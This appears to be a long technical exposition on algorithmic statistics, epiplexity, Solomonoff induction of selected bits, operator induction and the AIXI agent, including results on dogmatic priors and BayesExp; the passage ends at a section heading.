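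Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to draw the line in a talk in Tallinn in 1974, which *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) places at the start of the subject. His models are finite sets of strings. A set $S$ that contains $x$ gives a two-part description: $K(S)$ bits for the set and $\log_2 |S|$ bits for the position of $x$ in it, where $|S|$ is the number of strings in $S$. Kolmogorov's structure function gives the smallest second part that a model of at most $\alpha$ bits allows:

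$$h_x(\alpha) = \min\{\log_2 |S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le \alpha\}$$

Let $x$ be a 1,000-bit string that starts 1000101000001010. Every even-numbered bit is 0, and coin tosses determine the odd-numbered ones. The description lengths for the sets below are invented, and $K(x)$ is 540 bits.

| Set containing $x$ | Bits for the set | Bits to find $x$ in it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 bits | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
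| Those with 0 in every even place | 40 | 500 | 540 |
| The same, with the first 100 tosses fixed as in $x$ | 140 | 400 | 540 |
| Only $x$ | 540 | 0 | 540 |

With fewer than 20 bits we can't describe any set that contains $x$, so the structure function is infinite. At 20 bits it is 1,000, and at 40 it is 500, because the 20 extra bits of model remove 500 of the bits needed to pick out $x$ from the set. After that, each further bit of model removes only one bit, because the model has already captured the pattern and the extra bits just record individual tosses.

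A set is an algorithmic sufficient statistic for $x$ if its total equals $K(x)$, up to a constant. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* shows that, when model length is limited, the lowest total reaches $K(x)$ if and only if the limit allows such a set. Every set in the table except the largest qualifies, even the one that contains only $x$ and so treats every toss as part of the pattern. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) therefore picks the minimal sufficient statistic, the qualifying set with the shortest description. Here that is the set with a 0 in every even place, which gives 40 bits of pattern and 500 of noise.

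This set can't be used to predict bit 1,001, because all its members have 1,000 bits. $M$ would give nearly even odds for that bit and a high probability of 0 for the next, but without separating the 40 bits from the 500.

Models can also be functions that turn a shorter string into the data. The sophistication of $x$ is the length of the simplest such function that still belongs to a shortest description:

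$$\text{soph}(x) = \min\{K(f) : f(d) = x,\ K(f) + \text{length}(d) \le K(x) + c\}$$

Here $c$ is a small allowance, and $f$ must give an output for every input. Without that condition, $f$ could be the universal machine for every string, and $d$ could be the string's shortest program. Every string would then have almost no sophistication, because the machine has a fixed length.

Vitányi illustrates the division with a string of thirteen 10s, recorded by an observer who stopped at an arbitrary moment. The function repeats 10 and takes the number 13 as its input, so the number of repetitions counts as accidental, although it affects the length of the record. Sequences of coin tosses and strings that follow a very simple law both have a sophistication near zero.

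Kolmogorov called the strings at the other extreme absolutely non-stochastic. *Algorithmic Statistics*, by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, describes them as rare objects whose simplest adequate model is at least as complex as the object itself. In the technical sense, all their information is meaningful and none is noise. Kolmogorov doubted that nature produces them. Nobody can prove that a particular string has high sophistication, because high sophistication implies high complexity, and a formal system cannot prove that a particular string's complexity is above some constant.

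### Descriptions that may lose detail

The two-part descriptions above still reproduce every bit. If we want only the pattern, we can drop the second part and accept a copy that differs from the data. Such a description is called lossy. It requires a distance between strings and an allowed distortion $D$, and its shortest length is

$$r_x(D) = \min\{K(y) : \text{distance}(x, y) \le D\}$$

For example, let the distance be the number of differing bits, and let $x$ be the earlier 1,000-bit record that a 50-bit rule predicts correctly in 900 places. With $D = 0$, the description has to include the exceptions and takes about 524 bits. With $D = 100$, the rule's output is close enough to $x$ that the description needs only about 50 bits, plus a few to state the length. With $D = 500$, the shortest description would omit the rule as well as the exceptions, because every 1,000-bit string is within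 500 changes of either all 0s or all 1s.

This suggests a way to remove noise without knowing in advance how much there is. As $D$ rises towards 100, each extra error we allow shortens the description by about three bits or more. Beyond 100, the only bits left to save are those that describe the rule, so the curve becomes nearly flat, and the description at the bend gives the clean version of the data. The method depends on a suitable measure of distance. Counting changed bits works for isolated flips, but inserting one bit near the start of a string can change about half of the bits after it.

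### Patterns that a limited observer can find

Kolmogorov's division between structure and noise allows unlimited computation, so it sometimes counts data as structure when any real observer would see noise. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, the output's complexity is only 256 bits plus the length of the generator. $M$ would predict almost all of the output once enough bits had come in to identify the seed, but all million bits would look like noise to an observer with limited time.

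Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, adapt two-part description length to such observers. Let $X$ be a random source of data, and consider only models $P$ that can give probabilities and produce samples within a time limit $T$. The best model minimises the model's length plus the average length of the data:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\big\{\text{length}(P) + \mathbf{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\big\}$$

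The length of $P^*$ is the epiplexity of the source, a measure of its learnable structure. The average length of the data when encoded with $P^*$ is the source's time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. For any time limit polynomial in the length of the data, the output of a pseudorandom generator has nearly the highest possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. This matches the fact that an observer without the seed can learn almost nothing from the output within that limit.

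No one can search all fast programs for the best model, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A simple estimate takes the network's loss on each new piece of training data, subtracts the finished network's loss on the same piece, and adds up the differences. The total is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls at once. It is large when the network keeps improving for a long time.

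They tested this on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. A fixed rule computes each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. The networks saw random rows of 64 cells and had to predict each row's state 48 steps later.

| Rule of the automaton | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | low | low | quickly reaches the best loss |
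| 30 | maximal | almost none | makes no progress |
| 54 | medium | high | keeps improving with more computation |

All three rules are equally short, so Kolmogorov complexity hardly distinguishes between them. An observer with unlimited time could also run each rule and predict every row without error.

The order of the data also matters. In an experiment with recorded chess games, some networks read the moves and then the final position, while others read the position first. Given enough computation, reading the position first led to higher epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. Recovering the moves from the final position is much harder than working out the position from the moves, and Finzi and colleagues suggest that the harder task forces a network to learn more about the board. Kolmogorov complexity is the same for both orders, up to a constant.

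The estimates are less exact than the definition. The simple one subtracts one upper bound from another, so it may be too high or too low, and the network may not be the best model for its time limit. A more rigorous method encodes the training of one network on samples from another. Its figures are usually several times smaller, and it takes two to ten times as long, but it mostly ranks data sets in the same order. Zhang and Levin have since proposed an approximation that a network can use as a training objective, and *Compositional Objectives* (2026) analyses this approximation further.

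Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, assuming that certain functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For a million bits of data, this lower bound is a constant multiple of about 20 bits, far less structure than networks seem to extract from natural data.

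## Rules that predict only part of the data

The hypotheses discussed so far give a probability to every symbol of the record, but many useful rules cover only some of the symbols. In the sequence

00 11 11 00 11 00 00 11 …

every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits are free. Somebody might choose them by tossing a coin, on a whim, or by a procedure that no computer can carry out. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, remark that any child would soon predict the even bits. Whether Solomonoff's predictor would do so too had been an open question for six years.

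### Why the error bound does not apply

Solomonoff's error bound requires the whole sequence to come from a computable distribution. Suppose each even bit repeats the odd bit before it. If coin tosses supply the odd bits, such a distribution exists (toss a coin and write the result twice), and $M$ learns to copy. If no computable distribution describes the odd bits, the bound gives no guarantee for any bit, including the even ones.

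The regret bound holds on every sequence, but it limits only the total loss. Suppose a 50-bit hypothesis assigns probability 1/2 to each value of an odd-position bit, then predicts that the next bit will repeat it. On a 2,000-bit record where every copy is correct, the hypothesis loses 1,000 bits, all on the odd positions, so $M$ loses at most 1,050. If $M$ also loses 1,000 bits on the odd positions, it can lose at most 50 on the even ones. But the odd bits may have partial patterns that let $M$ lose only 700 bits there, and then the bound allows it to lose 350 on the even positions. The bound can therefore permit worse predictions of the copies when $M$ predicts the odd bits better.

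### The selected-bits theorem

Lattimore and colleagues found that the answer depends on how the predictor treats the missing probability, the share of $M$ that belongs to programs with no further output. Solomonoff's normalisation removes it at every step:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x0) + M(x1)}$$

The empty string gets probability 1, and every other string gets the product of the probabilities predicted for its bits. Other normalisations are possible, but Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, defends this one because it makes $M_{\text{norm}}(x)/M(x)$ as large as possible for every $x$, which gives the smallest constant in his error bound.

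For the theorem, a rule $f$ is a program that takes any finite string of bits and, after finitely many steps, returns 0, 1 or "no prediction". Let $\omega$ be an infinite sequence on which $f$ is right every time it makes a prediction, and suppose it makes predictions at infinitely many positions $n_1, n_2, n_3, \dots$ Then

$$\lim_{i \to \infty} M_{\text{norm}}(\omega_{n_i} \mid \omega_{<n_i}) = 1$$

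The copying rule predicts that the bit after any string of odd length will equal the string's last bit, and it makes no prediction for strings of even length. The odd bits can be arbitrary, and the theorem does not guarantee that they will be predicted correctly. On the even bits, a predictor that always guesses the symbol with the higher $M_{\text{norm}}$ will make only finitely many mistakes.

### Why the programs that break the rule lose their weight

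The programs that count towards $M$ need not halt, but if a program's output breaks the rule, we can always turn it into a program that halts by stopping it at its first mistake.

Take a program whose output begins 001101. Its sixth bit should have copied the fifth and did not. A fixed piece of extra code can run this program, compare each new bit with $f$ and halt at the first disagreement. The result is a self-delimiting program that outputs 001101 and nothing more. The same code works for every program that breaks the rule, so the weight of a rule-breaking string comes almost entirely from halting programs. If $x$ is the past and $\bar b$ the wrong next bit, then for some constant $c$

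$$M(x\bar b) \le c \cdot 2^{-K(x\bar b)}$$

Flipping the last bit of a string takes only a short instruction, so $K(x\bar b)$ and $K(xb)$ differ by at most a constant. With a larger constant $c'$, the probability of the wrong bit therefore satisfies

$$M_{\text{norm}}(\bar b \mid x) \le c' \cdot \frac{2^{-K(xb)}}{M(xb)}$$

Up to a constant, the right-hand side is now the share of the true record $xb$'s weight that comes from programs that write the record and halt. This share tends to zero along any infinite sequence. For an endless row of zeros, for example, $2^{-K}$ tends to zero while $M$ does not.

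The general statement is much harder to prove. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved it in an unpublished 2010 note, which Lattimore and colleagues cite as a private communication. In *The sum $2^{KM(x)-K(x)}$ over all prefixes x of some binary sequence* (2014), Andreev and Kumok, who had a copy of the note from Miller, confirm what it shows. They add that the share does not shrink on strings of zeros followed by a single 1, which marks where a program should stop. This is consistent with the result because an infinite sequence can begin with at most one such string.

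*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) reports finding no public proof of the 2010 result. It bounds the errors by a different method, which also implies the selected-bits theorem for any rule that returns an answer on every string.

### Rules that sometimes give no answer

A second theorem relaxes the condition on $f$ by allowing the rule to run forever on some strings, as long as it returns an answer, possibly "no prediction", on every initial stretch of the actual sequence. For example, suppose the sequence consists of programs that halt, each followed by the first bit of its output. A rule can predict these bits by running the programs. It would run forever on a sequence containing a program that never halts, but it always returns an answer on this one.

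The proof requires these answers because the extra code has to find a program's *first* mistake. It can identify the sixth bit as the first mistake only after checking the five bits before it. If $f$ runs forever on one of them, the check never ends, and the rule-breaking program never becomes a halting one.

A sequence can record, for each program in a list, a 1 if the program halts and a 0 if it does not. A rule can run each program and predict a 1 once the program halts. Before a 0, the program runs forever, so the rule never returns anything. Nobody can make the rule return "no prediction" in every such case, since that would solve the halting problem. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails for rules of this kind, but they leave the question open.

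### How the unnormalised prior fails

Without normalisation, $M$ can fail to learn even the copying rule. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence that always obeys the rule, but the probability $M$ gives to the correct even bit does not converge to 1.

The construction uses strings after which most of the weight belongs to programs that have stopped writing. Choose a number $n$, start with the empty string, and watch the running estimates of $M$ as they rise. Whenever the estimate for one of the two possible extensions passes $2^{-n}$, append the other bit. Each step abandons more than $2^{-n}$ of weight, so there are fewer than $2^n$ steps. After the last one, the two extensions of the final string $z$ have a total weight of at most $2^{1-n}$. But a program that contains only $n$ can carry out the whole procedure and write $z$ as it goes, so $M(z)$ is at least about $2^{-K(n)}$. The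 share of the weight that goes on to another bit is therefore at most about

$$2^{\,1-n+K(n)}$$

If $n$ is 40 and takes 12 bits to describe, this is one part in 134 million, up to a constant factor. The program for $z$ is still running, but the estimate it is waiting for will never pass the threshold.

The sequence joins such strings for larger and larger $n$, with every bit written twice. Infinitely often, just before a copy is due, $M$ assigns a substantial probability to there being no further output. The correct bit's probability still stays above some positive constant while the wrong bit's tends to zero, so guesses based on $M$ are eventually right. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think the failure occurs for some versions of the universal prior but not all.

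Normalisation has its own drawback, since a program can approximate $M$ from below but can approximate $M_{\text{norm}}$ only with estimates that may rise and fall. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, asks why anyone who accepts this weaker kind of approximation would not mix all the probability distributions that can be approximated that way. Lattimore and colleagues have a good answer for the narrower choice between $M$ and $M_{\text{norm}}$. The predictions of $M$ can also be approximated only in the weaker way, so normalising makes them no harder to approximate.

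### How fast the errors shrink

Lattimore and colleagues hoped that the errors on the selected bits might add up to no more than a constant times $K(f)$, much as they do when a program generates the whole sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that this is false, even for the rule that every even bit is 0. For suitable choices of the odd bits, the errors of $M_{\text{norm}}$ on the first $N$ bits add up to at least a constant times

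$$\frac{\log N}{(\log \log N)^2}$$

This expression grows without limit, but extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 1 for a million bits and about 10 for $2^{1000}$ bits.

If a program of $k$ bits can check whether a string obeys the rule, the sum of the squared errors is at most a constant times $k^4 4^k$. Each extra bit in the program raises this bound about fourfold, whereas the bound for a fully computable sequence grows only in proportion to $k$. Nobody knows whether the error itself can grow exponentially or whether the exponential growth comes only from the method of proof.

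The obstacle is the same as in the 2,000-bit example. It would disappear if the mixture contained a hypothesis that copies at the even positions and matches the predictions of $M$ at the odd ones. That hypothesis and $M$ would lose equally on the free bits, so the regret bound would apply to the copies alone. But the predictions of $M$ cannot be approximated from below, and the mixture generally does not contain this hypothesis.

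Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, works with a predictor for which the hybrid is available. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of random programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, it may answer at random. A universal mixture over such programs can itself be run as one of them, so other hypotheses can use its predictions. For a rule $f$, the expected sum of its squared errors on the selected bits is then at most

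$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(K(f) + C\big)\ln 2$$

where $C$ does not depend on the rule. If $K(f)$ is 50 bits, this is about 17 plus a constant.

The result also covers rules that give a probability, or a range of probabilities, for some positions and nothing for the rest. Kosoy's earlier paper, *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), represents such a rule by the set of all probability distributions that obey it. Given a countable list of rules, her forecaster converges to any rule on the list that the true distribution satisfies. Lattimore and colleagues left open the case of partial rules with probabilities for $M_{\text{norm}}$, and Kusum notes that it is still open.

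### Labels and images

Classification is the main practical reason to care about partial rules. In a sequence of images of letters, each followed by the letter it shows, the labels follow a fairly simple rule. The images depend on who wrote the letters and which pages were scanned, and they may have no simple distribution, or no computable one. The usual error bound would grow with the complexity of both the labels and the images. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but a realistic distribution over all films would be enormously complex, and it is unclear what "realistic" would mean.

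The selected-bits theorem implies that $M_{\text{norm}}$ eventually learns the labels anyway. For one-bit labels, Bauwens and Kuznetsov also prove a much better rate than for partial rules in general. If a $k$-bit program computes the label within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of the squared errors is at most a constant times $k^3 (\log k)^4$, where the constant depends on the time limit.

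Classifiers are easier because they all predict at the same positions, so a learner can take a majority vote of their predictions. With $2^k$ candidate classifiers, a learner who always follows the majority makes at most $k$ mistakes, since each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. The proof adapts this old method, called the halving algorithm. Partial rules in general may predict at different positions, so the learner can't rely on a majority vote.

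The sum of the errors themselves can still grow without limit, even if every label is 0. Bauwens and Kuznetsov avoid this with an online prior, which takes each image as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. The errors then add up to at most $k \ln 2$ plus a constant, for any images.

### Questions and answers

Solomonoff had already treated questions as given in a method he called operator induction. Its data are pairs of a question $Q_i$ and an answer $A_i$, in no particular order. The question might describe a mushroom, and the answer might be "edible" or "poisonous". In curve fitting, the question is a number and the answer is the value of an unknown function at that number, possibly with noise.

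Each hypothesis $O_j$ gives a probability $O_j(A \mid Q)$ to every answer for every question, and its weight $w_j$ is about $2^{-\text{length}(O_j)}$. Written as a conditional probability, his formula for a new answer is

$$P(A_{n+1} \mid Q_{n+1}) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \prod_{i=1}^{n+1} O_j(A_i \mid Q_i)}{\sum_j w_j \prod_{i=1}^{n} O_j(A_i \mid Q_i)}$$

The order of the pairs makes no difference because it does not affect the products.

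Suppose there are only two hypotheses about mushrooms. The first takes 5 bits and gives every mushroom a probability of one half of being poisonous. The second takes 10 bits and gives red mushrooms a probability of 90 per cent and brown ones 10 per cent. The second starts with 1/32 of the weight of the first. If the next ten mushrooms all fit the colour rule, each one multiplies the ratio of the second weight to the first by 0.9/0.5, and the colour rule ends with about 11 times the weight of the first hypothesis. The formula then gives a new red mushroom an 87 per cent chance of being poisonous.

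The new mushroom resembles the earlier red ones because the hypothesis that best explained their answers treats it the same way. A brown mushroom of exactly the same size and shape would count as a different case. The short description has to cover only the answers, unlike in sequence prediction, and the questions can be arbitrarily irregular.

Solomonoff shows that if a rule $\mu$ with a description of $k$ bits generates the answers, the expected sum of the squared errors, over every symbol of every answer, is below $k \ln 2$. He considers somebody who gets good answers to many questions about algebra and then asks about linguistics, where nobody would expect the errors to stay small. The bound allows for this, because a rule for both subjects has a much longer description than one for algebra alone. Good answers about algebra are evidence about linguistics only to the extent that the two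 subjects share a description.

### Predicting a summary

A label is one kind of summary of the data. People who defend Solomonoff induction against the charge of overfitting sometimes claim that a predictor universal for the full data is also universal for any computable summary of it, with error bounds at least as good. Whether this is true depends on what information the predictor has access to.

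Let $g$ be a program that reads a record and writes a summary of it, adding symbols as the record grows and never changing those already written. For example, $g$ might turn a series of satellite pictures into a series of the words "sunny" and "cloudy". Let $M_g(s)$ be the probability that $g$'s summary of the universal machine's output begins with $s$.

If the predictor forecasts each word from the earlier words alone, the claim holds under one further condition: that every record can continue with any next word. Any computable forecaster $\rho$ of the words then extends to a hypothesis about the pictures. It draws the next word according to $\rho$ and searches for a picture that $g$ would summarise by that word. This hypothesis takes about $K(\rho) + K(g)$ bits, so up to a constant

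$$M_g(s) \ge 2^{-K(\rho)-K(g)}\, \rho(s)$$

If $\rho$ takes 100 bits and $g$ takes 5,000, $M_g$'s forecasts lose at most about 5,100 bits more than $\rho$'s, however many millions of bits the pictures take.

A real predictor would also use the earlier pictures, and then the guarantee can fail. Suppose the summary consists of the even bits, which are all 0. From the earlier even bits alone, $M_g$ predicts the next one with a total loss of a few bits. But when $M_{\text{norm}}$ also uses the odd bits, Bauwens and Kuznetsov's result shows that no single bound on its total error holds for every choice of the odd bits. The individual errors still tend to zero.

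The claim holds if a computable source generates the full data. Merging several outcomes into one never increases the expected excess log loss, and it can make errors cancel. Suppose four pictures are equally likely and the predictor gives them 40, 10, 30 and 20 per cent. If the word "sunny" covers the first two, the predictor gives "sunny" 50 per cent, which is correct. The bound for the words is therefore at least as good as the bound for the pictures, but both depend on the complexity of the source of the pictures, which can be thousands of times larger than the complexity of a rule for the words.

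## How AIXI matches environments to its history

In Solomonoff's theory, forecasts don't affect the sequence being predicted, but an agent's actions affect what it observes next. A program can therefore account for the agent's observations only if it takes the actions as input. AIXI applies the universal prior to such programs and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

### Programs that answer actions

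In Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), the agent outputs an action $a_k$ in each cycle $k$, and the environment then returns a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_k$. The agent and environment are both Turing machines with private working tapes. Each can read a symbol from the other only after the other has written it, so $e_k$ can depend on the actions up to $a_k$ but not on later ones.

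Write $q(a_{1:k}) = e_{1:k}$ if the environment program $q$ returns the percepts $e_1$ to $e_k$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_k$. In cycle $k$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \,(r_k + \dots + r_m) \sum_{q \,:\, q(a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-\text{length}(q)}$$

where $m$ is the last cycle whose reward counts. The actions and percepts before cycle $k$ are the actual history, and the later ones are possibilities.

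The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum is the universal prior with actions added. It gives the total weight of the programs that return a particular series of percepts when given a particular series of actions. The bracket before it is the reward those percepts would bring from the present cycle on. Each sum over percepts averages over the replies the environment might give. Each maximum picks the best action for a later cycle, given the percepts received by then, and the $\arg\max$ at the front picks the action for the present cycle. Looking ahead matters because rewards may come late. A chess program that earned a reward only for winning would play badly if it maximised just the next reward.

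Exact matching enters through the condition under the last sum. A second form of the rule, which Hutter proves equivalent, shows this more clearly. AIXI takes the next action of the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_{q \,:\, q(a_{<k}) = e_{<k}} 2^{-\text{length}(q)}\; V^{\pi q}$$

where $V^{\pi q}$ is the total reward from cycle $k$ to cycle $m$ if $\pi$ acts in environment $q$, and $\pi$ ranges over the policies that would have taken the same actions so far. The sum contains only programs that return the actual observations and rewards for the actual actions. One wrong pixel or one wrong reward removes a program for good. A program's replies to other actions play no part in this test, and neither does any ability to predict the actions.

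### The same agent with probabilities

As with sequences, we can group the programs into probabilistic hypotheses. Let $\nu(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k})$ be the probability that environment $\nu$ returns the percepts $e_{1:k}$ to the actions $a_{1:k}$. The double bar marks the actions as given. The universal mixture over environments is

$$\xi(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k})$$

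with $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$ as the usual choice of weights. It agrees with the sum over programs up to a constant factor. After a history $h$, environment $\nu$ has the share $w_\nu(h) = w_\nu\,\nu(h)/\xi(h)$ of the total weight, where $\nu(h)$ is the probability it gave to the percepts in $h$.

The value $V_\nu^\pi(h)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the reward it can expect after $h$ if $\nu$ is the environment. Its value under the mixture is the weighted average

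$$V_\xi^\pi(h) = \sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\, V_\nu^\pi(h)$$

and AIXI follows a policy that makes this as large as possible. Later papers mostly replace the fixed last cycle by discounting, in which later rewards count for less, and rescale the total so that every value lies between 0 and 1.

### Two levers and an unreliable lamp

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers, and a lamp points to one of them. The lamp is connected to a sensor that detects which lever is going to pay, but the sensor is wrong one time in four. Each pull brings a reward of 1 or 0, and then the lamp shows its next position. Consider three environments, with invented lengths:

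- In the rigid environment (10 bits), the lever under the lamp always pays and the other never does.
- In the tolerant environment (14 bits), the lever under the lamp pays with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4.
- In the unrelated environment (12 bits), every pull pays with probability 1/2, whatever the lamp shows.

All three model the lamp's positions as coin flips, so the positions do not change their relative weights. The agent follows the lamp every time. Its first three pulls earn a reward, the fourth does not, and 18 of the next 24 do.

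| Pulls so far | Rigid | Tolerant | Unrelated | Chance that following the lamp pays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 5% | 19% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | 2% | 3% | 98% |
| 4 | 0 | 30% | 70% | 57% |
| 28 | 0 | 91% | 9% | 73% |

The rigid environment had almost all the weight after three pulls and lost it on the fourth. The tolerant environment gives such failures some probability, so it kept a quarter of its weight and later came to outweigh the unrelated one. Under any of the three environments, both levers are equally informative, because a failure under the lamp is as likely as a payment from the other lever. AIXI would therefore choose whichever pull is more likely to pay, and it would keep following the lamp even after the failure.

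As with the earlier noisy sequences, the tolerant environment stands for a family of programs that must each match the history exactly. The percentages in the table therefore come only from exact matches.

### Situations that never repeat

Many learning programs keep a table of states, such as the squares of a maze, and record how well each action has worked in each state. AIXI has no such table. If its formula has states at all, they are complete histories. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that each complete history occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime.

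Single percepts hardly ever recur either. Hutter considers an agent with a video camera, whose input and output words are typically about $2^{16}$ bits long. The agent runs for about $2^{32}$ cycles, but there are about $2^{65536}$ possible action-percept pairs. He sees no obvious universal similarity measure for merging these situations into a manageable number of states.

In the lever example, 28 lamp positions can form about 268 million different series, so the history leading up to the agent's 29th pull is almost certainly new. The earlier pulls still help predict the result of the 29th, because the tolerant environment uses the same few instructions for every pull. If a camera picture replaced the lamp's signal, the program would need extra bits to find the lamp in the picture, but only once. As in sequence prediction, the past helps predict what happens in a new situation only through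 short programs that cover both.

### Actions nobody has tried

The agent with the lamp never pulled the other lever. A fourth environment could give the same rewards as the tolerant one as long as the agent follows the lamp, but permanently lock both levers if it disobeys. Both environments gave every percept so far the same probability, so the ratio of their weights is still the same as in the prior. No number of further pulls that follow the lamp will change this ratio.

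Solomonoff's error bound also holds for AIXI, but only for predictions along the actual history. Hutter describes the actions in the proof as "pure spectators". To choose well, the agent also needs good predictions for actions it considers but may not take. Hutter calls an environment uniform if the errors for untried actions are at most a constant multiple of the errors for the action taken, and he concedes that some relevant environments are not uniform.

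Two of Hutter's examples show how much harder acting is than predicting. In one, the first action leads to a reward of either 1 or 0 in every later cycle, and two possible environments disagree about which action does which. Whatever a policy does first, it gets no reward in later cycles in one of them. In the other example, only one of $N$ actions gives a reward, and an agent may have to try the $N-1$ others before finding it. If naming an action takes 20 bits, the agent could fail about a million times, while a predictor facing a sequence with a 20-bit program would make at most 20 errors.

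Hutter thought it fairer to count the fatal first action as one wrong decision than as a lifetime of lost reward. Under this measure, he claimed without proof, AIXI's share of wrong decisions would tend to zero in every relevant environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports two results that later work proved. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. But Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI fails to approach the best possible behaviour in some computable environments.

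### A machine that prevents the test

Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI depends "slightly" on the choice of universal machine. In passive prediction, a different machine changes the total loss by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no such guarantee, by building machines on which it never tests a false belief.

Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always pull the left lever". Define an environment $\nu$ that gives percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$ for as long as the agent acts as $\pi$ would. After the first action that departs from $\pi$, it gives a reward of 0 forever. Now mix the two:

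$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Since $\xi$ gives every environment some weight, so does $\xi'$, and it is a legitimate universal mixture for some other machine. Leike and Hutter call its weights a dogmatic prior.

As long as the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts predict the same percepts equally well. The share of $\nu$ therefore stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, and that of $\xi$ at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If the agent departs from $\pi$, it can expect nothing from the first part and at most 1 from the second, so the value of departing is at most

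$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

Following $\pi$ is worth at least $V_\xi^\pi(h)$. While that is above $\varepsilon$, AIXI's only optimal action is the one $\pi$ would take.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, suppose the left lever gives a reward one time in ten, and the right lever would give one every time. Under $\xi'$, pulling the right lever has a value of at most 0.0099. As long as the left lever's value under $\xi$ is more than 0.01, AIXI keeps pulling the left lever. It comes to predict that lever's rewards very accurately while remaining wrong about the right lever.

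The machine behind this prior can be fairly close to an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter estimate that the interpreter that runs ordinary programs on it is about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits long, or seven bits here. In sequence prediction, a change of machine of that size would add a few bits of log loss over the whole future. The interpreter that runs this machine's programs on an ordinary one is longer because it has to contain $\pi$.

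The construction also works in tasks that should be easy. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it guesses correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep following $\pi$, so it does worse than random guessing. An AIXI that looks only one cycle ahead avoids this, because it expects to lose almost no reward by deviating from $\pi$ when it expects $\pi$ to guess wrong.

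For a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles, Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, under which every policy is optimal. Every program on the prior's machine starts with $m$ extra bits, which act as a key. Wherever the key has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it on. All keys are equally likely, so every series of actions produces the same mixture of actions after the flips, and therefore the same expected reward. The prior works only for a fixed $m$, and its machine is very strange when $m$ is large, because even the shortest program is longer than $m$ bits.

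### Replies to the dogmatic prior

One reply is to exclude such machines as unnatural. On a machine with no special instruction for either, a program that punishes every departure from $\pi$ is about as long as one that rewards it, so the two should roughly balance. This is plausible, but nobody has defined a natural machine in a way that would let us prove it. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short interpreters in both directions between a candidate machine and a reference machine, but note that someone still has to choose the reference machine. They also mention Markus Müller's attempt to weight universal machines by how easily they simulate each other, which failed because the stationary distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

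Hutter earlier defended AIXI as optimal by construction, because it maximises expected reward under its prior. Statisticians accept this reasoning for simple gambling problems, but it also applies to the agent that pulls the left lever forever. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for any policy and any rival that acts differently, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

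The prior matters less in environments where the agent can recover from mistakes. If the environment depends only on a current state that the agent can see, and the agent can always get back to every state, a Bayesian agent whose planning horizon grows without limit approaches optimal behaviour. The general remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and its average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero in every environment in the class, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

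To meet this guarantee, BayesExp runs experiments even when it has calculated that they will very probably lose reward or be dangerous. It can also meet the guarantee by entering a trap, because the best possible value there is low and easy to reach. The dogmatic agent and BayesExp thus fail in opposite ways, and Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard of optimality would be.

### How closely a program can approach AIXI

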